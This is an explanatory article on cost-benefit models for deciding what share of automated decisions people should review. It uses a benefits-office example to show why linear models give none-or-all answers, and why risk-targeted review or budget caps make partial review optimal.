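# Corner solutions in cost-benefit models of human review of automated decisions

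## What does a cost-benefit model of human review contain?

Many organisations that let software make decisions also pay people to check some of those decisions. A cost-benefit model of human review compares the cost of this checking with the losses it prevents, so that the organisation can decide how much checking to pay for.

A benefits office might use software to settle 10,000 claims a day. Most of the decisions are right, but the software denies some households money they should get and pays out some money that the office will later have to try to recover. The manager can have staff check all the claims before payment, none of them, or a share such as one in five. Each check costs wages, and checkers also make mistakes, so more checking is not automatically better. In the simplest version of the model, the cheapest share to check is either 0% or 100% (ties aside), which economists call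 a corner solution. Whether the manager should believe that answer depends on what went into the model.

### What counts as review

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, describes human oversight as an arrangement in which the machine makes a prediction and a person either accepts it or rejects it in favour of their own. For the benefits office, review means a check of this sort before the decision takes effect, so a reviewer who spots a mistake prevents the loss. The office can use a later audit to learn how often the software goes wrong, and may recover some money, but by then the household has already gone short.

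SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, uses both audits and review before payment. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors draw a random sample of households every month, interview them again and recalculate what they should have received. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate. Some states also run "preauthorization review", in which an experienced worker rechecks a case before any benefits go out. Of the two, only preauthorization review can stop a wrong payment. Caseworkers, not software, make the decisions under review, but the arithmetic of checking is much the same. Both checks use staff time. The utility formula in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) combines the transactions that people handle and the audits of automated ones into a single workload figure,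 with the same cost for each.

The share of decisions that people check is also separate from the time they spend on each one. Ten minutes on one claim in five takes as many staff hours as two minutes on every claim, but there is no reason to expect the two plans to catch the same errors. Chohlas-Wood simulates separately how many cases reviewers open and how many parts of each case they check. He assumes that checking a part takes ten minutes and corrects any error in it 50% of the time. He also assumes that when an AI tool has already pointed to a specific suspected error, the check takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.

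### The quantities and their values

Six quantities are enough for a basic model. The manager chooses the review share, and the other five describe the office.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review share | r | Fraction of automated decisions that a person checks before they take effect, from 0 to 1 | The manager's choice |
| Review cost | c | Cost of checking one decision | $2 |
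| Machine error rate | p | Fraction of automated decisions that are wrong | 5% or 3% |
| Error loss | L | Loss from one wrong decision that takes effect | $100 |
| Catch rate | d | Probability that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision | 0.8 |
| False-correction rate | f | Probability that a reviewer turns a right decision into a wrong one | 0.01 |

The numbers are invented and round. The two error rates can represent the same software before and after an upgrade. The $2 pays for three minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, the figure for wages and benefits in Chohlas-Wood's simulation. The $2 is somewhat low, since experienced caseworkers in a state case study that Chohlas-Wood cites needed a little under five minutes to check only the income entries in a case, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader review.

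The error loss, L, depends more on judgment than the other five quantities because the office decides what to count. It can include money the office cannot recover, the cost of an appeal, and the harm to a family that goes a month without support. A manager who counts only losses to the office's own budget will get a smaller L than one who also counts harm to claimants.

Review cost and catch rate look like separate facts about the office, but both depend on how long a check lasts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search and borrows a formula that Koopman published in 1946. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

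1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. For a three-minute check to catch 80% of errors, κ has to be about 1.9 minutes. Pushing the catch rate to 90% would then take about 4.3 minutes and raise the cost of a check from $2 to $2.86. The exact curve is an assumption (and Lijo finds that some results change under other curves), but it is hard to imagine a job in which a longer look costs nothing or never finds anything more. The basic model fixes the length of a check, and with it both c and d, so that the review share is the only thing left to choose.

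### Building the cost equation

The model adds up what an average decision costs the office, in wages and in mistakes. There are four parts.

The office pays for the checks. If it reviews a fraction r of decisions at c each, that comes to rc per decision.

A fraction 1 − r of decisions go unchecked. A fraction p of these are wrong, and each wrong one costs L, which adds (1 − r)pL to the average cost per decision.

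A reviewed decision is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer misses an error with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost of missed errors is rp(1 − d)L.

Reviewers also change some correct decisions to wrong ones. A reviewed decision is correct before review with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer then makes it wrong with probability f. These errors add r(1 − p)fL to the expected loss.

Together these give the expected cost per decision when the review share is r:

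C(r) = rc + (1 − r)pL + r[p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fL].

Suppose the manager has staff review one claim in five, picked at random, and the software is wrong 5% of the time. Of the day's 10,000 decisions, 500 are wrong. About 100 of those are among the 2,000 that people review, and reviewers fix 80 and miss 20. The other 1,900 reviewed decisions were right, but reviewers turn 19 of them into errors. The remaining 400 wrong decisions go out unreviewed. The table shows the daily cost at this error rate and at 3%.

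| Daily cost at r = 0.2 | p = 5% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for 2,000 checks | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Errors among the 8,000 unreviewed claims | $40,000 (400 errors) | $24,000 (240 errors) |
| Errors that reviewers miss | $2,000 (20 errors) | $1,200 (12 errors) |
| Right decisions that reviewers spoil | $1,900 (19 errors) | $1,940 (19.4 errors) |
| Total | $47,900 | $31,140 |

The false-correction rate, in the fourth row, matters even when it is much lower than the miss rate, because reviewers see far more right decisions than wrong ones. If the machine gets 3% of decisions wrong, reviewers who miss 20% of those errors and wrongly change 1% of the right decisions create more errors than they miss.

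One more symbol makes the equation shorter. The net cost of review, k, is what reviewing one more decision adds to expected cost:

k = c + (1 − p)fL − pdL.

The net cost to the office of reviewing one decision, k, is the cost of the check plus the expected damage from a false correction, minus the expected loss avoided by catching an error. Review reduces the office's costs when k is negative. The equation simplifies to C(r) = pL + rk, where pL is the cost with no review and rk is the net cost of the reviews.

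This simple result depends on four assumptions. Each check must cost $2 whether the office makes a hundred or ten thousand of them, and reviewers must be as accurate at the end of a long queue as at the start. Each wrong payment must do $100 of damage regardless of how many others went out that day. Claims must also be drawn for review at random, because a reviewer who gets the most doubtful claims (targeted review) will see a higher error rate than the average p.

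### What published models leave out

These calculations descend from the cost-loss model, which has only two costs and is usually credited to a 1977 paper by Murphy. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) contains the standard form. A system either sends an answer to a person, at a fixed cost whether or not the answer is faulty, or releases it, which brings a larger loss if the answer is faulty. This treats the reviewer as perfect, so in the benefits office's terms d = 1 and f = 0.

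Models still commonly assume that reviewers make no errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies software that decides the cases it scores as very likely or very unlikely and passes the rest to people. It assumes perfect reviewers and a cost of one unit per review. It assigns no cost to wrong decisions and instead maximises the number of correct ones within a fixed review budget, although it notes that a version with weighted costs is possible. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) does assign costs to errors in its simulated heart-disease clinic, one for a missed case and another for a false alarm. But a patient whom the software refers to a doctor incurs only a fixed cost, and the paper's closed-form rules for whom to refer hold only if the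 doctor makes no errors.

Assuming a perfect reviewer makes review look better than it is. In the benefits office, at a 5% machine error rate, a reviewed decision costs $3.95 on average: $2 for the check, $1 for missed errors and $0.95 for false corrections. With a perfect reviewer it would cost $2, so the assumption removes nearly half of the cost. Chohlas-Wood's simulation makes only part of this assumption. Its reviewers never introduce an error, but they often fail to fix one.

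Other models let reviewers err in both directions but describe their accuracy with a single number. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) models software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In its illustrative figures, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert's review costs 1. The expert is right with probability a, whatever the true answer, so a reviewer who corrects 80% of wrong decisions must also spoil 20% of right ones. That may be a fair description of an expert who looks at the river data and decides afresh, but it is badly off for a clerk who sees the software's answer and mostly leaves it alone. In the benefits office, it would raise the expected damage of false corrections from $0.95 to $19 per check.

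*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) has the equation most similar to the one above, for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Accepting a field that is correct with probability q costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c + r_H L, where r_H is the probability that the field is still wrong after review. In the notation of the benefits office, r_H is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f, or 1.95% when the software errs 5% of the time.

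In the compact form, Lonkar holds r_H fixed while q varies, even though changing the software changes what reviewers see. At a 3% error rate, the same staff, with the same d and f, leave 1.57% of reviewed fields wrong. Keeping the catch rate and the false-correction rate separate avoids this problem.

Lonkar asks organisations to record the two mistakes separately, and also to record cases that the reviewer cannot settle and sends up to someone else, which the equation leaves out. The paper contains no data on any of these. Yu and colleagues and Chohlas-Wood also assume values for reviewer performance, so the d and f of real reviewers are probably the least certain numbers in this kind of model.

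### Linear, convex and concave costs

The last part of a model is the curve of total cost against the share of decisions reviewed, which runs from 0 to 1. The manager looks for the lowest point on this curve. If that point is at either end, the model has a corner solution, and total cost is lowest when the manager reviews none or all of the decisions. If it lies strictly between the ends, the model has an interior solution, and total cost is lowest when the manager reviews only some of them.

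Three made-up curves show the possibilities. All of them start at $10 per decision with no review and finish at $8 with full review.

- A linear cost changes by the same amount with every step. At review shares of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% it reads $10, $9.50, $9, $8.50 and $8. The plot is a straight line, and so is C(r) = pL + rk.
- A convex cost bends upwards, like a bowl. It might read $10, $8, $7, $7 and $8. The first block of review saves $2, the next saves $1, the third saves nothing and the last adds $1. The lowest point is somewhere between 50% and 75%, an interior solution. An office could face a curve like this if its first reviewers had time to spare and its last ones were on overtime.
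- A concave cost bends downwards, like a dome: $10, $11, $11, $10 and $8. A little review makes matters worse, perhaps because the office must train a team before it gets much out of it, and each further block does better than the one before. The middle of a dome is never lower than both of its ends, so there is always a corner solution.

A convex cost curve can have an interior solution, but doesn't always. Costs of $10, $7, $5, $4 and $3.50 form a convex curve because the savings shrink at every step, but the cost keeps falling, so reviewing 100% of decisions is still cheapest.

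Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write total cost as the sum of automation cost, oversight cost and expected harm, each depending on a level of automation between 0 and 1. This level is broader than a review share, because it also reflects how hard the system is to override and how slowly people notice failures. The paper overlooks corner solutions when it states that total cost has zero slope at the level that minimises it. That is true of an interior solution, but at a corner, where the level is 0 or 1, the slope need not be zero. The paper's convexity condition does not rule out a corner, because it requires only that no part of the cost bends downwards. A sloping straight line meets that condition and has no point of zero slope. Srivastava and Sah add that someone would have to estimate the cost functions before an organisation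 could use the model. Until then, nobody knows whether a given office's total cost curve is U-shaped or a straight line.

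## Why does a linear model recommend reviewing none or all of the decisions?

In the basic model of the benefits office, total cost changes by the same amount with each claim the office reviews, so its graph is a straight line. If the line slopes down, every review saves money and the office should review all claims. If it slopes up, every review loses money and the office should review none.

### The slope of the cost line

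The full cost equation shortens to C(r) = pL + rk because the rpL terms cancel. Unreviewed claims contribute pL − rpL, and the errors that reviewers miss contribute rpL − rpdL. Only rk, the net cost of the reviews, depends on the share r that the manager chooses to review. If k is negative, the total cost is lowest when the manager reviews every claim (r = 1), and if k is positive, it is lowest when the manager reviews none (r = 0). The best share is the same whether k is −$0.01 or −$10, although the savings are much larger at −$10.

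When the software gets 5% of claims wrong, a check costs $2 in wages, adds $0.95 of expected damage from false corrections and prevents $4 of expected loss, so its net cost is k = 2 + 0.95 − 4 = −$1.05. At a 3% error rate, a check adds $0.97 of expected damage and prevents only $2.40 of expected loss, so k = 2 + 0.97 − 2.40 = +$0.57.

| Review share | Cost per decision at p = 5% | Cost per decision at p = 3% |
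|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| 25% | $4.74 | $3.14 |
| 50% | $4.48 | $3.29 |
| 75% | $4.21 | $3.43 |
| 100% | $3.95 | $3.57 |

With 10,000 claims a day, reviewing every claim saves the office $10,500 a day at the higher error rate and wastes $5,700 a day at the lower one. Reviewing half of the claims halves the saving or the waste.

Other linear models give the same result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models unreviewed errors as compounding. When it sets the compounding to zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and to review nothing otherwise.

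### The break-even error rate

Between 3% and 5% there is an error rate at which review neither saves nor loses money. Setting k to zero and solving for p gives

p* = (c + fL) / [(d + f)L] = (2 + 1) / (80 + 1) = 3/81, or about 3.70%.

The $3 in the numerator is the cost of checking a correct decision, consisting of $2 in wages and a 1% chance of doing $100 of damage. The $81 in the denominator is the difference, before wages, between checking a wrong decision, which prevents $80 of expected loss, and checking a correct one, which causes $1. With the running example's numbers, the net cost of a check is k = 3 − 81p, so each percentage point added to the error rate p lowers it by 81 cents.

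Factories have had a simpler version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming set it out in his book *Out of the Crisis* for companies deciding whether to inspect the parts they buy. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes it, the company divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. It should inspect every part if the fraction that is defective is higher than this ratio, and none otherwise.

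One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix once it was inside a set, so testing would break even if 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. Testing lost the company about $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store did best to check every transaction.

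Deming's ratio corresponds to c/L, the value of p* when reviewers are perfect (d = 1 and f = 0). For the benefits office, c/L is 2%, while p* is 3.70%. If the office's software had an error rate of 3%, a manager who assumed perfect reviewers would expect full review to save $1 per decision, but it would lose $0.57 per decision.

### Why the cheapest share is at an end

The result does not depend on the office's particular numbers. On a straight line, the cost at any share r is

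C(r) = (1 − r)C(0) + rC(1),

which is a weighted average of the costs at the two ends. An average cannot be lower than the smaller of the numbers that go into it, so no partial share can be cheaper than the better end. A concave cost curve lies on or above this line, so the same holds for it. If k is exactly zero, every share costs the same, and the manager can pick any of them.

Reviewing only some of the decisions can have a lower total cost than reviewing none or all of them only if total cost falls and then rises as the share reviewed increases from 0 to 1. The slope must therefore change from negative to positive. A straight line has a constant slope, and the slope of a concave curve can change sign only from positive to negative.

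Reviewer mistakes change k, and can change its sign, but the line stays straight as long as d and f are the same for every check. It curves only if later checks are worth less, or cost more, than earlier ones.

*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) includes a bend of this kind. In its model, human oversight of an algorithm lowers the insurance premium, and the cost of oversight rises more steeply near full review. Partial oversight was best in every screening case the paper computes and in all but one of the diagnostic cases. Full oversight was best in the exception, where the paper set the cost of oversight lowest. The partial results follow from the cost curves chosen for the model, so they are little evidence of how often real oversight costs bend that way.

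### How much the jump matters

The recommendation changes abruptly at the break-even error rate. At 3.6% the cheapest policy is to check nothing, and at 3.8% it is to check all 10,000 claims. A manager could hardly tell these two rates apart, but the cost changes smoothly, and choosing the wrong policy costs only |k| per decision, which is close to zero near break-even.

| Machine error rate | k | Cheapest review share | Daily cost of choosing the other end |
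|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | +$0.570 | 0% | $5,700 |
| 3.6% | +$0.084 | 0% | $840 |
| 3.7% | +$0.003 | 0% | $30 |
| 3.8% | −$0.078 | 100% | $780 |
| 5.0% | −$1.050 | 100% | $10,500 |

At an error rate of 3.8%, the office spends or loses about $37,000 a day under the best policy, and picking the wrong one adds roughly 2%. A manager who is confident that the error rate is within a tenth of a percentage point of break-even can therefore choose either policy with little effect on the total.

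That confidence may be hard to get. The loss from a wrong choice depends on how far the true error rate, rather than the estimate, is from 3.70%. If auditors examine 1,000 random claims to estimate the rate, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. If the true rate were that far on the wrong side of break-even, the office would lose about $4,900 a day. If the manager believes the rate is 3% when it is really 5%, the office loses the full $10,500. So the jump itself isn't a concern, because losses near break-even are small, but the office still needs a good estimate of the error rate.

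Switching between no review and full review is expensive mainly when changing the number of reviewers is expensive. At three minutes a check, full review takes 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers working eight hours each. Suppose it costs $5,000 to recruit and train each of them (a made-up figure). An office that switched from no review to full review when the error rate reached 3.8% would pay $315,000 to save $780 a day, and would need over 400 days to recover the money. If the error rate fell below 3.7% in the meantime, the office would be employing 63 people whose checks cost more than they saved. The basic model leaves out the cost of hiring and dismissal, so a manager who follows it month by month could spend more on switching than they would lose by keeping either policy.

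### When free review does harm

Wages are only part of k, so review can lose money even when the reviewers are unpaid. Suppose volunteers do the checking, so that c = 0, and an upgrade has cut the software's error rate to 1%. Of the day's 10,000 claims, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right. The volunteers check them all, fix 80 of the wrong ones and spoil 99 of the right ones, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 119. Each check has a net cost of k = 0.99 − 0.80 = +$0.19, so the office loses $1,900 a day.

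Review at zero cost reduces errors only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f. With the office's reviewers, that requires a machine error rate above 1/81, or 1.23%. Lonkar derives a similar condition, that review is worthwhile only if the machine's accuracy is below 1 − r_H − c/L, where r_H is the share of reviewed items still wrong afterwards. If checking costs nothing, this requires only that people leave fewer errors than the machine made. That becomes harder as the machine improves.

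The office's false-correction rate of 1% may be too low. Ventavid, a vendor, cites a 2015 study by Judi See in which inspectors of precision-made parts caught 85% of the defective parts but also rejected 35% of the good ones. Even ignoring wages, using such inspectors would lead to fewer mistakes than accepting every part only if more than 29% of the parts were defective. A factory might still want them, since scrapping a good part usually costs less than shipping a bad one. These figures come from a vendor's summary and concern manufactured parts, so they are at best weak evidence about claims processing.

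*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tests more directly whether people improve a machine's output when they can change it. In the experiment, 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how 20 US high school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each student, participants saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. Participants stated which source they preferred, and the researchers kept the two sources' recommendations within two percentile points of each other.

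The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to a group whose recommendations were submitted unchanged. The other 184 could adjust the number before submitting it. Everyone could earn 15 Swiss francs for a prediction within five percentile points of the truth, and the bonus shrank as the error grew.

The unchanged recommendations were off by 17.4 percentile points on average, and the predictions that people could adjust were off by 18.0 (p = 0.04). Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they were less likely to change those where an adjustment would have helped most. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 points from the truth, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did adjust the worst recommendations, they also moved them less, by 9.6 points compared with 11.3. The people who could make adjustments were still more confident in their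 predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

The loss of accuracy is small, around 3% of the average error, and it comes from one task. The participants weren't experts, received no feedback, and had no information that the statistical model lacked. A caseworker who can phone a claimant or check a pay slip has a better chance of spotting the software's errors. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might do better, but suggest that they might also lose accuracy by following the recommendations less closely. The experiment doesn't give separate values for d and f, because its predictions can be off by any amount rather than simply right or wrong. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that review must have some benefit before wages are subtracted.

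The cost equation leaves out one benefit of letting people change an algorithm's output, which is that they are more willing to use the algorithm. Participants chose it over another person 66% of the time when they could not change its output, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. An organisation that struggles to get people to accept software at all might tolerate slightly worse decisions in exchange for that willingness.

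### Uncertainty about k

A manager who does not know whether k is positive or negative might think it prudent to review some of the claims. If the aim is to minimise expected cost, it isn't. Averaging over the possible values gives

E[C(r)] = E[pL] + rE[k],

which is another straight line. Suppose the manager thinks 3% and 5% are equally likely error rates. The average k is (0.57 − 1.05)/2 = −$0.24, and the best choice is to review everything, at an expected $3.76 per decision against $4.00 with no review. Reviewing half would cost $3.88. It would protect the manager from being completely wrong, but expected cost gives no credit for that.

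If the error rate and the loss per error are uncertain and correlated, the manager has to average k itself rather than put the average of each into the formula. Suppose the office is equally likely to face a 3% error rate with losses of $140 per error or a 5% rate with losses of $60. The average rate is 4% and the average loss is $100, which would again give k = −$0.24 and a recommendation to review every decision. But k is about zero in the first case and +$0.17 in the second, so its true average is about +$0.08. The office should therefore review nothing, and partial review is still not optimal.

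Economists have studied the same problem for a planner who must choose between two treatments for a population without knowing which is better. Manski, in work on fractional treatment rules, finds that a planner who maximises expected welfare gives everyone the same treatment, except in ties, if welfare is linear, and may divide the population if it is not. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) finds that the planner also gives everyone the same treatment when the objective is linear in regret, which is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, but often divides the population when large regrets get more than proportional weight. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that a planner who wants to keep the worst possible regret small will also divide the population. In all of these cases, the split results from how the planner weighs outcomes, not from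 uncertainty alone.

### Caps and floors

Many organisations review a fixed share of decisions because they have a limited number of reviewers or because a rule sets a minimum. Such a cap or floor can make a partial share the best choice even when cost is linear in the share reviewed. It narrows the range of allowed shares, and the best share is still at one end of that range.

Suppose the benefits office has staff for 3,000 checks a day, so r cannot exceed 0.3. At a 5% error rate it should make all 3,000 checks, which lowers the cost per decision from $5.00 to about $4.69. At 3% it should make none, and the cap makes no difference. Lonkar's framework includes a limit like this, either on the share of documents that go to review or on reviewers' hours. Because the claims in the basic model are all alike, it doesn't matter which 3,000 the staff check. Where claims differ, the choice matters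 a great deal, and Yu and colleagues send the cases with the largest expected saving to review first.

The cap also makes extra capacity valuable. At 5%, each additional check would save $1.05 after paying the reviewer $2, so the manager could offer up to $3.05 for it, perhaps as overtime. An office that reviews 30% of its claims under these conditions would save more by reviewing all of them if it had the capacity, so the 30% is not evidence that partial review is best.

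A floor forces the office to review some claims even when the model recommends reviewing none. If a rule requires the office to check at least 10% of claims, the office should check exactly 10% when the error rate is 3%, at an extra cost of $570 a day. At a 5% error rate, the rule costs nothing because the office would review everything anyway. Legislators may have good reasons for a floor that the model leaves out, such as making a person answerable to claimants. Sele and Chugunova point to Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which broadly prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. For decisions under such a prohibition, the floor is close to 100%, and the remaining question is how to make the checks useful.

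### Should the manager accept the answer?

If the claims are alike and the costs are proportional, then reviewing none or all of them is correct, because checking a fraction of them gives only that fraction of the benefit. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a car-parts buyer who receives 1,000 units a day from a supplier with three known defects in the last million. With no inspection, the chance that a day's delivery contains a defect is about 0.4%. Testing 260 of the 1,000 units reduces it to 0.3%, testing 510 to 0.2% and testing 760 to 0.1%. Each additional quarter of the work removes about a quarter of the risk, so if the first quarter is worth doing, the rest is too.

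Papadakis, who worked on quality systems in manufacturing, compared Deming's rule with several factory cases and found that practice followed it, with savings where the rule called for 100% inspection. Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A few selected cases can't show how often the rule fits, but they show that inspecting everything can be a sensible long-term policy and doesn't necessarily mean that someone left a cost out of the model.

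Fairness can also favour a corner solution. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms calling for "equal treatment of equals" often prevent a planner from dividing a population. Two households with identical claims might reasonably object if a person reviewed only one of them. In the linear model, the office can treat them equally at no extra cost, because either reviewing every claim or reviewing none is already the cheapest policy.

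The first objection to accepting the corner solution is that L, the cost of an error, is hard to estimate. Baudin calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but says the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The benefits office has the same difficulty putting a figure on hardship. At a 3% error rate, full review becomes the cheaper policy once an error costs more than about $140. A manager who sets L at $100 would therefore employ no reviewers, but adding $50 for the strain on a family would lead the same manager to have people check every claim. The manager has no measurement to show which figure is right. This is an awkward basis for a decision about 63 jobs, but it is a reason to estimate L more carefully, not to review half the claims.

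Reviewing no decisions also removes the evidence that the error rate is low enough to justify the policy. SPC for Excel cautions that a company following Deming's rule must still inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis notes that one of the rule's assumptions is that no batch comes from a process that has gone out of control. A benefits office that stopped reviewing decisions when the error rate was 3% would need another way to notice if a software update had raised it to 6%.

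The assumption that all claims are alike is the least likely to hold in a real office. The software's chance of making a mistake is different for a single adult with one employer than for a family with three irregular incomes. If the manager can tell these claims apart beforehand, each has its own k, which can be negative for the family even when the average k across all claims is positive.

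## What changes when cases differ and the riskiest are reviewed first?

In the linear model, every check has the same net cost, k, because the office picks claims for review at random. A random batch of any size has the average error rate, so the last check of the day is worth as much as the first. If the office can tell beforehand which claims the software has probably got wrong, it can check those first, and each later check is worth less. Reviewing some but not all of the claims then usually costs least.

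### A separate decision for each claim

Let p(x) be the probability that the software is wrong about claim x, given what the office knows about the claim before anyone checks it. The net cost of reviewing that claim is the old formula with p(x) in place of the average. With the office's numbers, it is

k(x) = $3 − $81 × p(x).

Checking a claim saves money if p(x) is above 3.70%, the same break-even rate as before. Each claim still has a corner solution, since the office should check it if p(x) is above that rate and leave it alone otherwise. The best share of claims to review is the fraction above the break-even rate, which can be between 0 and 100% because some claims are above the rate and others are below it.

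Suppose the software's 3% error rate is an average over three kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Claims a day | Error probability | Errors a day | Net cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7,000 | 0.5% | 35 | +$2.60 |
| Moderate | 2,500 | 5% | 125 | −$1.05 |
| Complex | 500 | 28% | 140 | −$19.68 |

The office should check the moderate and complex claims, which are 30% of the total, and let the simple ones through.

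| Policy | Errors among the reviewed claims | Cost per decision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review none | 0 | $3.00 | $30,000 |
| Review a random 30% | 90 | $3.17 | $31,710 |
| Review the riskiest 30% | 265 | $1.75 | $17,535 |
| Review all | 300 | $3.57 | $35,700 |

Both 30% policies need 3,000 checks and $6,000 in wages, but their total costs differ by more than $14,000 a day. A manager who knew only the 3% average would employ no reviewers and give up a saving of $12,465 a day. About four-fifths of that saving comes from the 500 complex claims.

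The abrupt switch between no review and full review also goes away in this example. Suppose the average error rate was 5% before the upgrade, and each kind of claim went wrong five-thirds as often, at 0.83%, 8.3% and 46.7%. Under the linear model, full review would be the best choice, at $3.95 per decision. But the error rate for simple claims is still below 3.70%, so the cheapest policy is again to review the other 30%, at about $2.32. The share of claims reviewed can still jump when there are only three kinds. It would fall from 30% to 5% if the error rate for moderate claims dropped to just under 3.70%. With many kinds of claim, spread over many error rates, the share would change in small steps.

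The optimum is still a corner solution only if every claim's chance of error is on the same side of the 3.70% break-even rate. That could happen if even the software's least reliable decisions were wrong less than 3.70% of the time, or if even its most reliable ones were wrong more often than that.

### Chow's reject option

This rule dates back to Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which studied machines that read printed characters. Poor printing or noise in the device can make a character ambiguous. The machine can name the character or reject it, and in practice a person usually handles the rejected ones. Chow assigned a weight to each outcome and looked for the policy with the lowest expected total weight.

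*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold in that later account to a ratio of three costs:

(cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right).

The machine should reject a character if its probability of error is higher than this ratio. For the benefits office, with a perfect reviewer, the ratio is (2 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 2%. This is also Deming's ratio, but Deming compared it with the defect rate of a whole supply, while Chow's rule compares it with the error probability of each item, so it can be best to inspect only some items.

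Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the chance of error is above or below a threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that costs 0.2 when an error costs 1. The machine should give a positive answer whenever the probability of "positive" is above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, the benefits office only needs to know whether the error rate for complex claims is above or below 3.70%, so it doesn't matter whether the rate is 20% or 28%.

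Chow also considered how to make as few errors as possible when the rejection rate is fixed in advance. A manager with a fixed number of reviewers faces the same problem.

### What a limited budget changes

If the office has staff for only 1,000 checks a day, it should plainly check the 500 complex claims first and spend the other 500 checks on moderate ones. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove a general version of this. In their set-up, one model decides alone and another decides with help from an expert. The organisation may ask the expert about at most a fraction β of cases. Let s(x) be 1 if it asks about case x and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is then

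E[loss without help] + E[s(x) × (loss with help − loss without help)].

The first term is the same whatever the organisation does. The second is an average over cases, and each case contributes an amount proportional to its own s(x). The problem is therefore linear and can be solved separately for each case, by asking for help wherever it lowers the expected loss. This applies the straight-line argument from the basic model to each case.

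When the budget is limited, asking about one case leaves fewer questions for the others. Pugnana and colleagues account for this by adding a charge, λ, for every question. This lets them treat each case separately and ask only if the expected saving is more than λ. They set λ so that the questions still worth asking just fit the budget. If β is 10%, λ is the saving that 90% of cases fall short of. If the budget covers every case where help is useful, λ is zero.

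Economists call λ a shadow price, the amount by which total cost would fall with one more unit of the scarce resource, here one more check. Adding λ to the office's own costs raises the error probability at which a check is worthwhile from 3/81 to (3 + λ)/81.

| Checks available a day | Claims the office reviews | Shadow price | Error probability at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 complex | $19.68 | 28% |
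| 1,000 | 500 complex, 500 moderate | $1.05 | 5% |
| 3,000 or more | All complex and moderate | $0 | 3.70% |

The shadow price already subtracts the reviewer's $2, so a manager with capacity for 300 checks could pay up to $21.68 for another one. Beyond 3,000 checks, extra capacity is worth nothing to the office, which should leave the spare reviewers idle or give them other work.

The theorem assumes that the expected savings vary continuously, so that no large group of cases is tied. The three-band example breaks this assumption. With 1,000 checks, only 500 are left for the 2,500 moderate claims, which are all equally risky. Checking any 500 of them gives the same expected cost, so the office could draw lots, but some households would then be checked while others with equally risky claims were not. Without the budget, claims with the same risk get the same treatment.

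### Why the cost curve bends

Yu and colleagues, who modelled the warnings about warm water in the Columbia River, prove that the lowest achievable cost is convex in the number of cases reviewed. In their proof, reviewing a case changes total cost by that case's expected saving, regardless of which other cases people review. The best n cases to review are therefore those with the largest expected savings. Each additional review saves no more than the one before it, so the lowest achievable cost is convex.

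Their result is for a budget of *at most* n reviews, so the cost levels off once the useful reviews run out. If the office has to do *exactly* n reviews, the cost starts to rise at that point.

| Share of claims the office must review | Cost with random selection | Cost with the riskiest first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 5% | $3.03 | $2.02 |
| 10% | $3.06 | $1.96 |
| 30% | $3.17 | $1.75 |
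| 50% | $3.29 | $2.27 |
| 75% | $3.43 | $2.92 |
| 100% | $3.57 | $3.57 |

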